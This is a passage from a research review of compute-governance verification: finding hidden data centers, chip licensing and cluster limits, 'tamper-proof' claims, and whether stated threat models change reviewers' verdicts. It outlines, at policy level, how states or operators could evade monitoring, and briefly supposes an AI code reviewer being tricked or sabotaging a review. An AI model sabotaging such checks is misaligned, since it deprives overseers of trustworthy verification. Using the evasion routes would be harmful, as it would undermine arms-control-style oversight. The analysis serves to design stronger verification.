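Koopmanschap and Barten say they assess only technical feasibility, and they warn that legal, commercial and political obstacles may matter sooner. Their figure of 10,000 H100s, above which satellites can find data centers, comes from a single analysis. They describe active concealment as "under-investigated".

They do give separate results for sites that nobody has hidden and sites that somebody has. The difference is large because each search method depends on something that a determined operator, or its government, can control:

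- An operator that generates its own electricity doesn't appear in a utility's records.
- A state can refuse to let surveillance aircraft into its airspace.
- An operator can cut off the network it uses for training from the outside world, which removes the traffic that might give it away.
- Vibration sensors have to be near the suspected site, and the operator can dampen the vibrations.

Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining satellite images with power records because they consider the two independent. A building that looks ordinary from above might still use a suspicious amount of electricity. This works for sites that nobody is hiding, but an operator who expects both searches could defeat both by putting the chips in a plausible-looking factory with its own power plant.

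They are most confident about chips that inspectors have already found. For these chips, they expect that cameras, inspectors, power and network measurements, built-in chip controls and reruns of declared work would together be technically sufficient to prevent violations. If doubts remained, the operator could cut power to the whole site from a single point.

That conclusion depends on who the adversary is. If a government suspects one of its own companies, the police can make sure that the power goes off, but if the government is the operator, it controls the power itself. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge part of this problem, since they don't model how rival states such as the United States and China would check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. Their verdict is convincing for a state policing its companies but not for rival states policing each other.

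### Ranking mechanisms by whom they might stop

Scher starts from three threat actors:

- a secret state project with good security and perhaps hidden data centers
- an established AI developer that the authorities know about and that generally obeys the law
- rogue academics and other researchers with few resources, who may act out of ideology

These descriptions give no budgets or headcounts, but they separate problems that need different tools. An inspector can audit a known company, but somebody has to find a secret project first. Scher therefore expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects. For declared organizations, Scher prefers automated methods, such as having an AI system check all research code for forbidden work. Rogue researchers may publish their results, so monitoring public research might catch some of them.

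Specifying an adversary can improve a design. Suppose a state tests new training methods on a small secret cluster but wants to do the final training run on its large, monitored clusters, which hold most of its compute. Inspectors could search the code of every large declared run for useful, previously unknown methods. Finding one would suggest that secret research had taken place. Scher notes that this code review can't stop a state that does both the research and the training in hidden data centers.

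The 28 mechanisms fall into four groups, and Scher ranks those within each group by an informal judgment of benefits and drawbacks. The benefits include effectiveness against the three actors, and the drawbacks include privacy concerns, the research still needed and the difficulty of implementation. Because each group has only one ranking, readers can't tell which of these factors decided a mechanism's place. Signed statements from several employees that no forbidden research is under way rank sixth of the twelve mechanisms for declared organizations. Scher says they are cheap but would be "ineffective against a highly competent adversary". Secure workplaces without personal devices rank last, though they would probably be harder to evade.

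A government worried about only one of the three actors would need to reorder the list. Separate rankings for each actor would make this easier, and Scher's text already contains some of the judgments needed to produce them.

Some of Scher's safeguards apply to the people doing the checking. A researcher's home country might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, and an international judge might have to approve searches. Scher warns that badly designed measures could help a government suppress legitimate research or its political opponents. Reviewers who use AI to check code would also have to make sure that nobody could trick the AI and that it wasn't sabotaging the review. These concerns are the start of a second threat model, in which the verifier or its tools are the adversary.

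### The "tamper-proof" charge

Ansari complains that writers on governance often treat "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property, and Koopmanschap and Barten provide some evidence for this. The regime they consider sufficient includes "tamper-proof cameras", but they don't specify an attacker or a grade of protection. They list such cameras in five of the eight proposals they reviewed, although the label is theirs and the original proposals may have been more careful. Ansari also describes a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues for "tamper-proof" limits that would stop a chip after a set amount of computation.

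But the criticism that proposals treat hardware as tamper-proof is too broad for the more technical work. Shavit relies on tamper evidence, Petrie and Aarne distinguish tamper-evident from tamper-responsive enclosures, and CNAS matches the hardware to how hostile the setting is. Ansari also uses the term "tamper-proof", describing flexHEG's processor as sitting inside a "tamper-proof enclosure".

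RAND's 2024 working paper on hardware-enabled governance, as Ansari reports it, is another partial exception. It covers two mechanisms. Under offline licensing, a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its license expires. Under the "fixed set", a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a preapproved group of other chips.

RAND warns that more research is needed to keep such mechanisms secure "even when in the physical possession of an adversary". This identifies the attacker's access, which is the most important fact about a chip owner. A reviewer would still want to know the attacker's skills and budget, because a reseller with basic tools and a state laboratory can both have physical possession of a chip.

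Ansari's suggested tiers for commercial, non-state and state attackers are a good remedy, but writers could start smaller by replacing each use of "tamper-proof" with a phrase that names the attacker, such as "tamper-evident against a company's own technicians". If they can't name one, they haven't yet decided what the device has to do.

### After the alarm

The response to cheating gets less attention than detection. Sastry and colleagues mention civil and criminal penalties and suggest reducing a violator's access to chips. These could deter a company, but a state that makes its own chips, or has already stockpiled them, has less to fear from them. Koopmanschap and Barten say their analysis stops at detection and doesn't consider what response would be enough to deter violations.

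Scher notes that the draft treaty requires each party to prohibit and prevent the banned research but doesn't specify enforcement in detail. Scher estimates that making the research illegal would cut worldwide effort on it to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative and dependent on credible enforcement. The estimate is more plausible for companies, investors and academics than for a secret state project, because the state running the project would also be responsible for prosecuting it.

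An agreed procedure may not be enough either. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit any site in a member state at short notice, and the state has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever requested such an inspection. A reviewer should therefore ask whether a procedure exists, who would start the response, and what political consequences they would face.

### The case for leaving the threat model out

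Authors can have good reasons to skip most of these steps. Sastry and colleagues discuss chip registries, a reserve of compute that governments could release gradually, a joint international research center and several kinds of control built into chips. Each would need its own threat model, and some have barely been designed. The nineteen authors also disagree about which of these ideas are desirable. They say that they omit many security details about the controls built into chips and offer "directions for investigation rather than shovel-ready interventions". They add in a footnote that a threat model will eventually help to decide which assurances are desirable. The paper was meant to persuade engineers that the questions were worth their time, and a list of unsolved attacks on every idea could have obscured that argument.

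Judging an idea against a strong adversary too early can also lead people to abandon it before it improves. The first classifiers for AI workloads would have failed badly against a state, but Rahman and Tajdari later improved theirs by training it on examples of disguised work. If reviewers had insisted on resistance to states from the start, that classifier might never have been built. Even a weak classifier can be useful against a careless company.

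A threat model can also lead designers to defend only against attacks they already know about. Sastry and colleagues considered slowing the connections between chips so that nobody could join enough of them for a large training run. A threat model for this mechanism would probably have focused on tampering with the limiter. But developers have since found ways to train models with much less communication between chips. Ansari cites research in which large-scale training needed a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, and reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. These methods weaken the mechanism even if nobody tampers with the limiter.

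That example also shows the value of writing assumptions down. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues described massively decentralized training as "currently technically infeasible" and warned that progress on it would make compute harder to govern. A reader in 2026 can therefore see which assumption to recheck. Recording it took only a few dated sentences and didn't require a list of attacks.

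Some authors may worry that a published threat model would help cheaters. Scher says verification research could become "a guide for evaders", but thinks the paper adds little to that risk and that the benefits of more detailed proposals outweigh it. This argument is persuasive for broad categories of attack but less so for working methods, which authors can leave out of a public paper while still naming the categories they considered.

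The bigger problem with skipping the threat model is that caveats tend to disappear when others cite the work. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing Shavit, write that proof-of-training protocols "verify what was run in a privacy-preserving way", but Shavit left the secure and efficient version of those protocols to future research. They also include built-in chip controls in the regime they consider sufficient, although Sastry and colleagues called controls of this kind "highly speculative". Koopmanschap and Barten do say elsewhere that the proposed solutions are unfinished, and their argument ultimately relies on shutting sites down. But a policymaker who read only their description of the regime could think that the tools already exist.

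How much detail a proposal needs about attackers therefore depends on its conclusion. Sastry and colleagues called their enforcement mechanisms unproven, so they could postpone describing the attackers. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that a regime would be sufficient, and a claim of sufficiency should specify whom the regime can stop.

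## Whether explicit threat models change what reviewers accept

Authors are more likely to name the adversary if doing so affects how people judge their proposals. A direct test would be to give two groups of reviewers the same mechanism, show only one group a threat model, and compare the verdicts. None of the work discussed below did this, so the evidence is indirect, and its quality varies widely.

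The most useful evidence is a field study in New York, where security staff changed the city's defenses after learning a threat modeling method. Research on attacks against machine-learning models is the next most useful, because reviewers in that field changed what they were willing to believe. Security specialists' reviews of chip mechanisms cover the right subject but have no comparison group. Experiments that count the threats people find include comparison groups but end before anyone makes a decision.

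### What acceptance means

Accepting a governance mechanism means something different to each kind of reviewer. Workshop experts decide whether an idea deserves more research, peer reviewers decide whether a paper should be published, funders decide whether to pay for the work, and officials decide whether to put a mechanism in a rule. Security engineers decide whether the mechanism would survive an attack, which they can't do without an attacker in mind.

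Reviewers who agree about the attacker can still reach different verdicts. According to a threat modeling report from the Dutch cyber security center, NCSC (2025), whether software is "secure enough" depends on its use, its stakeholders and their appetite for risk. A threat model describes the attacker but doesn't determine how much risk an official should accept.

Peer reviewers rarely publish their reasons for accepting a paper. In July 2025, O'Gara and colleagues gave a ten-minute spotlight talk at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning about their report on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which discusses possible attacks on each mechanism. The discussion of attacks may have impressed the organizers, or they may simply have liked the topic.

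Funders can choose the adversary before anyone submits a proposal. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* names nation-state hackers as a threat and gives priority to designs that are secure against tampering. Naming the adversary probably influences which projects get money, although the funder might have picked the same projects without naming one.

Officials usually start from a policy goal, which affects how much failure they can tolerate. In CSIS's *Trusted Chips*, Andreas Schumacher suggests that a trade restriction might count as a success at 80% compliance, while an export control agency might be satisfied with 95% and defense uses might need more. A percentage can't replace an adversary statement, though, because the harm also depends on who gets the chips. If 5% of 100,000 exported H100 chips were diverted to thousands of different owners, the loss might not matter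 much, but a single buyer who collected all 5,000 could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in under four months.

Schumacher wants policymakers to settle four questions before they discuss "trusted" chips: which chips to cover, which systems to cover, who or what the policy protects and with what certainty, and whether the solution is commercially viable. The answers would specify a guarantee but no adversary. Specifying the guarantee can still change a reviewer's verdict. A certificate that a chip came from a trusted supply chain protects the buyer, whereas export controls are meant to keep chips away from certain buyers. Schumacher therefore doesn't count trusted chips among the ways to improve export control compliance.

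### Security specialists on chip mechanisms

Later reviewers drew much of their material from RAND's 2024 working paper on hardware-enabled governance, which looked for technical solutions that might exempt some chips from export controls. RAND kept both of its mechanisms, offline licensing and the "fixed set" of chips, as ideas worth developing, but did not settle how skilled or well funded an attacker they had to resist.

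Rohlf (2024), a security specialist writing on a personal website, reviewed that paper together with CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*. Rohlf assumes the attacker is a state that can buy the devices in large quantities, extract their firmware and search it for flaws, and try to steal the source code from the engineers who wrote it. Rohlf considers physical attacks "usually not insurmountable" for such an attacker, expects it to find and use any flaw, and therefore argues that the mechanism must be "near perfect" to have long-term value.

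CNAS cites the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a protected processor that guards the phone's secrets, as similar technology that has held up fairly well. Rohlf agrees that it has, but argues that an adversary trying to get around export controls would invest far more than anyone spends on unlocking phones. CNAS's own categories resolve much of the disagreement, because the iPhone is a reasonable comparison for a reseller who spends little and fears discovery, but a poor one for a state that doesn't care who notices.

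Rohlf also wants the cost of an attack to grow at least in proportion to the number of chips. The compute counter in the example would fail this test because of its firmware flaw. A design that made the attacker extract a separate key from every chip would do better. Rohlf adds that a mechanism gives no protection unless every chip covered by the export controls has it, because the adversary will otherwise use chips without it.

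Rohlf narrows the proposals without rejecting them. The review ends with open questions for policymakers and engineers, and it recommends both papers to readers.

The workshop behind O'Gara and colleagues' report took place in August 2024 and brought together researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy, but the report doesn't list the participants. O'Gara and colleagues describe the adversary using CNAS's three contexts, which range from attackers who spend little and fear discovery to attackers who spend heavily and don't mind being seen. They treat the chip's user as a possible attacker and want protection against well-resourced attackers, "potentially up to and including state-level actors".

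Thinking about attacks clearly affected the designs in the report:

| What the attacker might do | Response in the design |
|---|---|
| Forge a license for a chip | The issuer signs each license, and the chip checks the signature |
| Use one license twice on the same chip | Licenses carry rising serial numbers, and the chip rejects old ones |
| Use one license on several chips | Each license names the chip it is for |
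| Reset the chip's ordinary performance counters | A secure meter that the user can't reset replaces them |
| Tamper with the software that manages the cluster | The chips encrypt their connections, and the supply of keys limits how many can work together |

The response in the last row depends most on the adversary. O'Gara and colleagues say that management software may be the easiest solution for a friendly operator, since it already shows which chips are connected. They doubt that it could enforce a limit on an unfriendly operator without leaving cheap ways around it. The workshop endorsed the responses in the first three rows, which come from a licensing design that James Petrie had already published.

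The attacks had much less effect on which mechanisms the review kept. O'Gara and colleagues began with four: verifying training and other AI work, verifying how a cluster is connected, verifying location, and offline licensing. In the end they still called all four "especially promising", even though their analysis suggests that some are easier to defeat than others.

For example, suppose a rule caps the size of a cluster, and an operator wants to train one model across several clusters that are supposed to be separate. Each cluster can process different data and then share averaged results. O'Gara and colleagues note that a few compromised devices could carry those results between clusters, so the operator wouldn't have to tamper with every chip. They also expect better decentralized training methods to weaken cluster limits and workload checks more than licensing or location checks. A reviewer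 comparing the cheapest attack on each mechanism might have put cluster limits below licensing, but the report doesn't rank them.

The report's plainest downgrade is based on production time rather than on attackers. O'Gara and colleagues consider designs that need major changes to chips "less promising" because such designs could take several years to reach production, while unmonitored chips keep accumulating. This is in tension with their security goals, since protection from a state is likely to need new hardware.

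O'Gara and colleagues do define their terms in relation to attackers. A device is "tamper-proof" if no relevant attacker has the capabilities and budget to tamper with it, and "tamper-resistant" if tampering costs more than some of them can afford. By this definition, nobody can call a device tamper-proof without deciding which attackers are relevant. Yet later in the same report, they still call memory that wipes itself when someone interferes with it "tamper-proof" without specifying an attacker.

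### Finding more threats

These reviews can't show whether the stated adversary caused the verdict, because every reviewer had one in mind. Researchers have run controlled experiments on threat modeling, but most compare one method with another and measure how many threats people find.

Opdahl and Sindre compared attack trees with misuse cases in experiments with students. A misuse case starts with a diagram of what legitimate users do with a system and adds what hostile ones could do. The students tended to find more threats with attack trees. In *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting*, practitioners who did similar tasks at their own workplaces also found more threats with attack trees. But according to *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (2024), the difference among practitioners wasn't statistically significant.

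In the workplace experiment, misuse cases also tended to elicit threats from earlier stages of development than attack trees did. Most of the governance mechanisms in this literature exist only on paper, so their designers might learn something by trying misuse cases before attack trees.

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, observed 57 final-year master's students in computer science using STRIDE, Microsoft's six-category method. It measured productivity (valid threats found per hour) and the correctness of the results. Such studies usually separate precision, the share of reported threats that are real, from recall, the share of real threats that people find. A team with high precision and low recall produces a list that looks convincing but omits many real threats.

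*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared teams that applied STRIDE to a system's components one at a time with teams that applied it to the interactions between components. According to *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation*, the teams that examined interactions did better. This fits the compute-counter example, where someone checking the counters one by one could easily miss the secretly joined clusters.

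Finding more threats doesn't necessarily change a reviewer's decision. If twenty new attacks all cost more than the cheapest known one, the attacker's best option stays the same. A single cheaper attack, such as the stolen keys in the compute-counter example, could change the decision. The experiments count every valid threat equally, whether or not it is cheaper than those already known.

Reviewers also do a different job from the people in these experiments. They usually receive a list of threats and have to judge which ones are real and serious. None of the earlier studies cited in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* looked at how to support that judgment. That paper is a registered report, a study plan submitted for review before data collection. Its participants will all judge threats using material the researchers supply, instead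 of drawing their own diagrams first, which is closer to what a reviewer does.

### Changing decisions

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends threat modeling for questions about which attack paths exist, what they would cost an attacker, and where a control would help most. Most experiments address only the first question. The best evidence about controls comes from *The Battle for New York*, for which Stevens, Votipka and colleagues worked with New York City Cyber Command in 2017.

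The command protects the computer systems of a city government with more than 300,000 employees. Before the study it didn't use threat modeling, and relied mainly on commercial security products that met city and industry guidelines. The researchers taught 25 volunteers from its staff a method called Center of Gravity, which comes from military planning. It works like this:

1. State the objective that the defenses serve.
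2. List the assets that support it, and find the one on which all the others depend. That asset is the center of gravity.
3. Work out what the asset does, what it needs in order to do it, and what would stop those needs from being met.
4. For each weakness, list who or what could take advantage of it and what they would need.
5. Write a plan that removes the weaknesses or denies attackers what they need.

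Each volunteer took a one-hour class and then spent an hour applying the method to their own job. After 30 days, 23 of the 25 agreed that the method was useful in their daily work, and 20 said they had made it part of their routine. Together they proposed 147 ways to reduce threats, 64% of which were new to the organization. They also identified new threats in eight areas, including weaknesses in physical access control.

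The command began carrying out the plans for those eight areas within a week. According to Stevens and colleagues, over the next 120 days the defenses the volunteers designed blocked 541 unique intrusion attempts, prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts and fixed three vulnerabilities in public-facing servers. The organization changed what it did, which is a good deal more than producing a longer list of threats.

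It is harder to say how much of this came from threat modeling. Stevens and colleagues had no comparison group because they were working in a live operation. Any structured hour with an expert might have produced useful ideas, and some of the new defenses might have been adopted anyway. It is also unclear how many of the 541 attempts the old defenses would have stopped. A second group that spent the same two hours in ordinary brainstorming would have helped answer both questions.

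The volunteers were also in a better position to act than most governance reviewers. They analyzed systems they worked on every day, in an organization that could adopt their plans. In governance, an author usually writes the threat model, and an official who has never met the author decides what to do with it.

Center of Gravity differs from the threat models described in this report. It treats every threat as having the same motive, to exploit a critical weakness, so one list can cover state hackers, insiders and badly trained staff. Users work out what each threat requires, but don't have to choose the strongest attacker to withstand. The New York results are therefore evidence for structured thinking about attacks, and only indirectly for naming an adversary.

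In *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025), 17 of 26 interviewees agreed that threat modeling is widely used, eight disagreed and one didn't mention it. Most took a lightweight approach, and five who worked in regulated fields such as cars or medicine mentioned formal methods. Companies that depended on a cloud provider often checked only whether the provider's security features were sufficient, and left the provider to deal with the underlying threats. A governance designer who uses an off-the-shelf trusted execution environment relies on the chip's maker in the same way, but the maker never agreed to deal with a hostile owner.

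### The precedent in machine learning

Researchers who study attacks on machine-learning models had a similar argument earlier and largely settled it. They had found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel it. Many groups then published defenses and reported that their classifiers resisted attack.

Robustness claims were hard to compare until researchers specified what the attacker could do. A common definition lets the attacker change an image by at most ε. A prediction is robust if it is correct and no change within that limit can make it wrong, and robust accuracy is the share of test images with robust predictions. The same classifier might score 60% at a small ε and close to zero at one four times larger, so the score can't be interpreted without knowing ε. Researchers also had to say whether the attacker could see inside the model or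 only query it.

A stated threat model wasn't enough by itself. Many groups tested their defenses only with existing attacks, which weren't designed for those defenses. Other researchers then studied each defense, built an attack tailored to it, and often reduced its robust accuracy to almost nothing. Under later guidance in the field, authors were expected to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and limits, and to report their best attempt to break their own defense as an attacker who understood it. Reviewers could then reject a paper for lacking a specific test, where earlier they could only say they weren't convinced.

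Rahman and Tajdari's experiments with disguised AI training follow this pattern, since their evaders adapted to the classifier and in the last round studied its internals. This kind of testing is practical for a classifier because anyone with the program and some computing power can attack it. A protective enclosure for chips is much harder to test, because somebody has to build samples, pay a laboratory to break them, and perhaps keep the methods secret. A journal or funder could require an adversary statement right away, but a serious hardware test would cost far more and take far longer.

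A standard adversary makes results comparable, but the precedent also shows that it can draw attention away from the adversaries people should worry about. Limits on small pixel changes became popular partly because they are easy to measure, though a real attacker trying to fool a camera might cover the lens or hold up a different picture. If governance researchers all adopted the covert company as their standard, they could end up with well-tested mechanisms that no treaty could use.

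### Other explanations

Reviewers who describe a stronger attacker may have been more skeptical to begin with. Rohlf volunteered a critique, compares the mechanisms to copy protection on films and music, and doubts the premise of most compute rules, that larger models are more dangerous. The workshop's report, by contrast, has two authors with a stake in the ideas it reviews. Gabriel Kulp was first author on RAND's paper, and Petrie had proposed the licensing design.

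Still, Rohlf and the workshop report agree on much of the engineering. Both consider today's trusted execution environments too weak for the job, warn about attackers extracting secrets, and suggest deriving keys from physical differences that nobody can copy. They disagree mostly about the outlook, with Rohlf asking for near perfection and O'Gara and colleagues asking for more research. Assuming the same adversary could explain the agreement, and temperament or self-interest much of the disagreement.

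Mechanisms also change between reviews. By August 2024, the workshop could consider Petrie's detailed licensing design, with its serial numbers and chip identities, as well as RAND's more general description, so a warmer reception might reflect the better design. Attackers improve too, and O'Gara and colleagues observe that the electron microscopes and ion beams used to inspect and alter chips are getting cheaper. A fair comparison would therefore need reviews of the same version of a mechanism at the same time.

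Politics is the most serious rival explanation for what officials do. The House committee that passed the Chip Security Act required location checks without describing the smuggler, so it chose the bill's goal well before choosing any adversary. Schumacher notes that a "trusted" label could also serve as a disguised trade restriction. An official who wanted the restriction would have no reason to care whether the label stopped an attacker.

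The US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip in the 1990s with a built-in back door that let government agencies listen to calls once they had established their authority to do so. Concerns about privacy and about weaknesses that could leak information kept it from wide use. This was a political defeat, but the critics were also applying their own threat model, in which the government might abuse the back door and others might find a way in. Public opposition and security analysis both weighed against the chip, so we can't tell from the outcome which mattered more.

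Concern for security can also lead to threat modeling, rather than the reverse. In *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features*, interviewees whose customers didn't take security seriously were less likely to use threat modeling. If careful organizations both write threat models and reject weak mechanisms, the two will be correlated even if the threat models have no effect.

Politics and temperament are poor explanations for the detailed changes, however. Designers add a serial number to a license to prevent a particular attack, which they had to think of first. So there is fairly good evidence that threat models improve designs, but little evidence that they change which designs officials adopt.

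### How to test it

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would write three versions of one proposal, identical except that the first names no adversary, the second names a company that fears exposure, and the third names a state with the chips in its own laboratory. They would assign reviewers to versions at random and ask each reviewer to accept, narrow or refuse the mechanism. Random assignment would spread skeptics evenly, and using one proposal at one time would rule out improvements in the design as an explanation.

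If 60% of reviewers accepted the version with no adversary and 40% accepted the version with a state adversary, the researchers would need about 95 reviewers per version, or 285 in all, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference at a 5% significance level. If acceptance fell from 60% to 20%, they would need only about 20 per version, or 60 in all. That is still nearly twice the 32 experts RAND interviewed for its study of model theft.

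A funder could run a cheaper version with proposals it already receives. It could randomly choose half of its applicants, ask them for a one-page adversary statement, and see whether reviewers funded different mechanisms. It could also check whether those applicants changed their designs before submitting.
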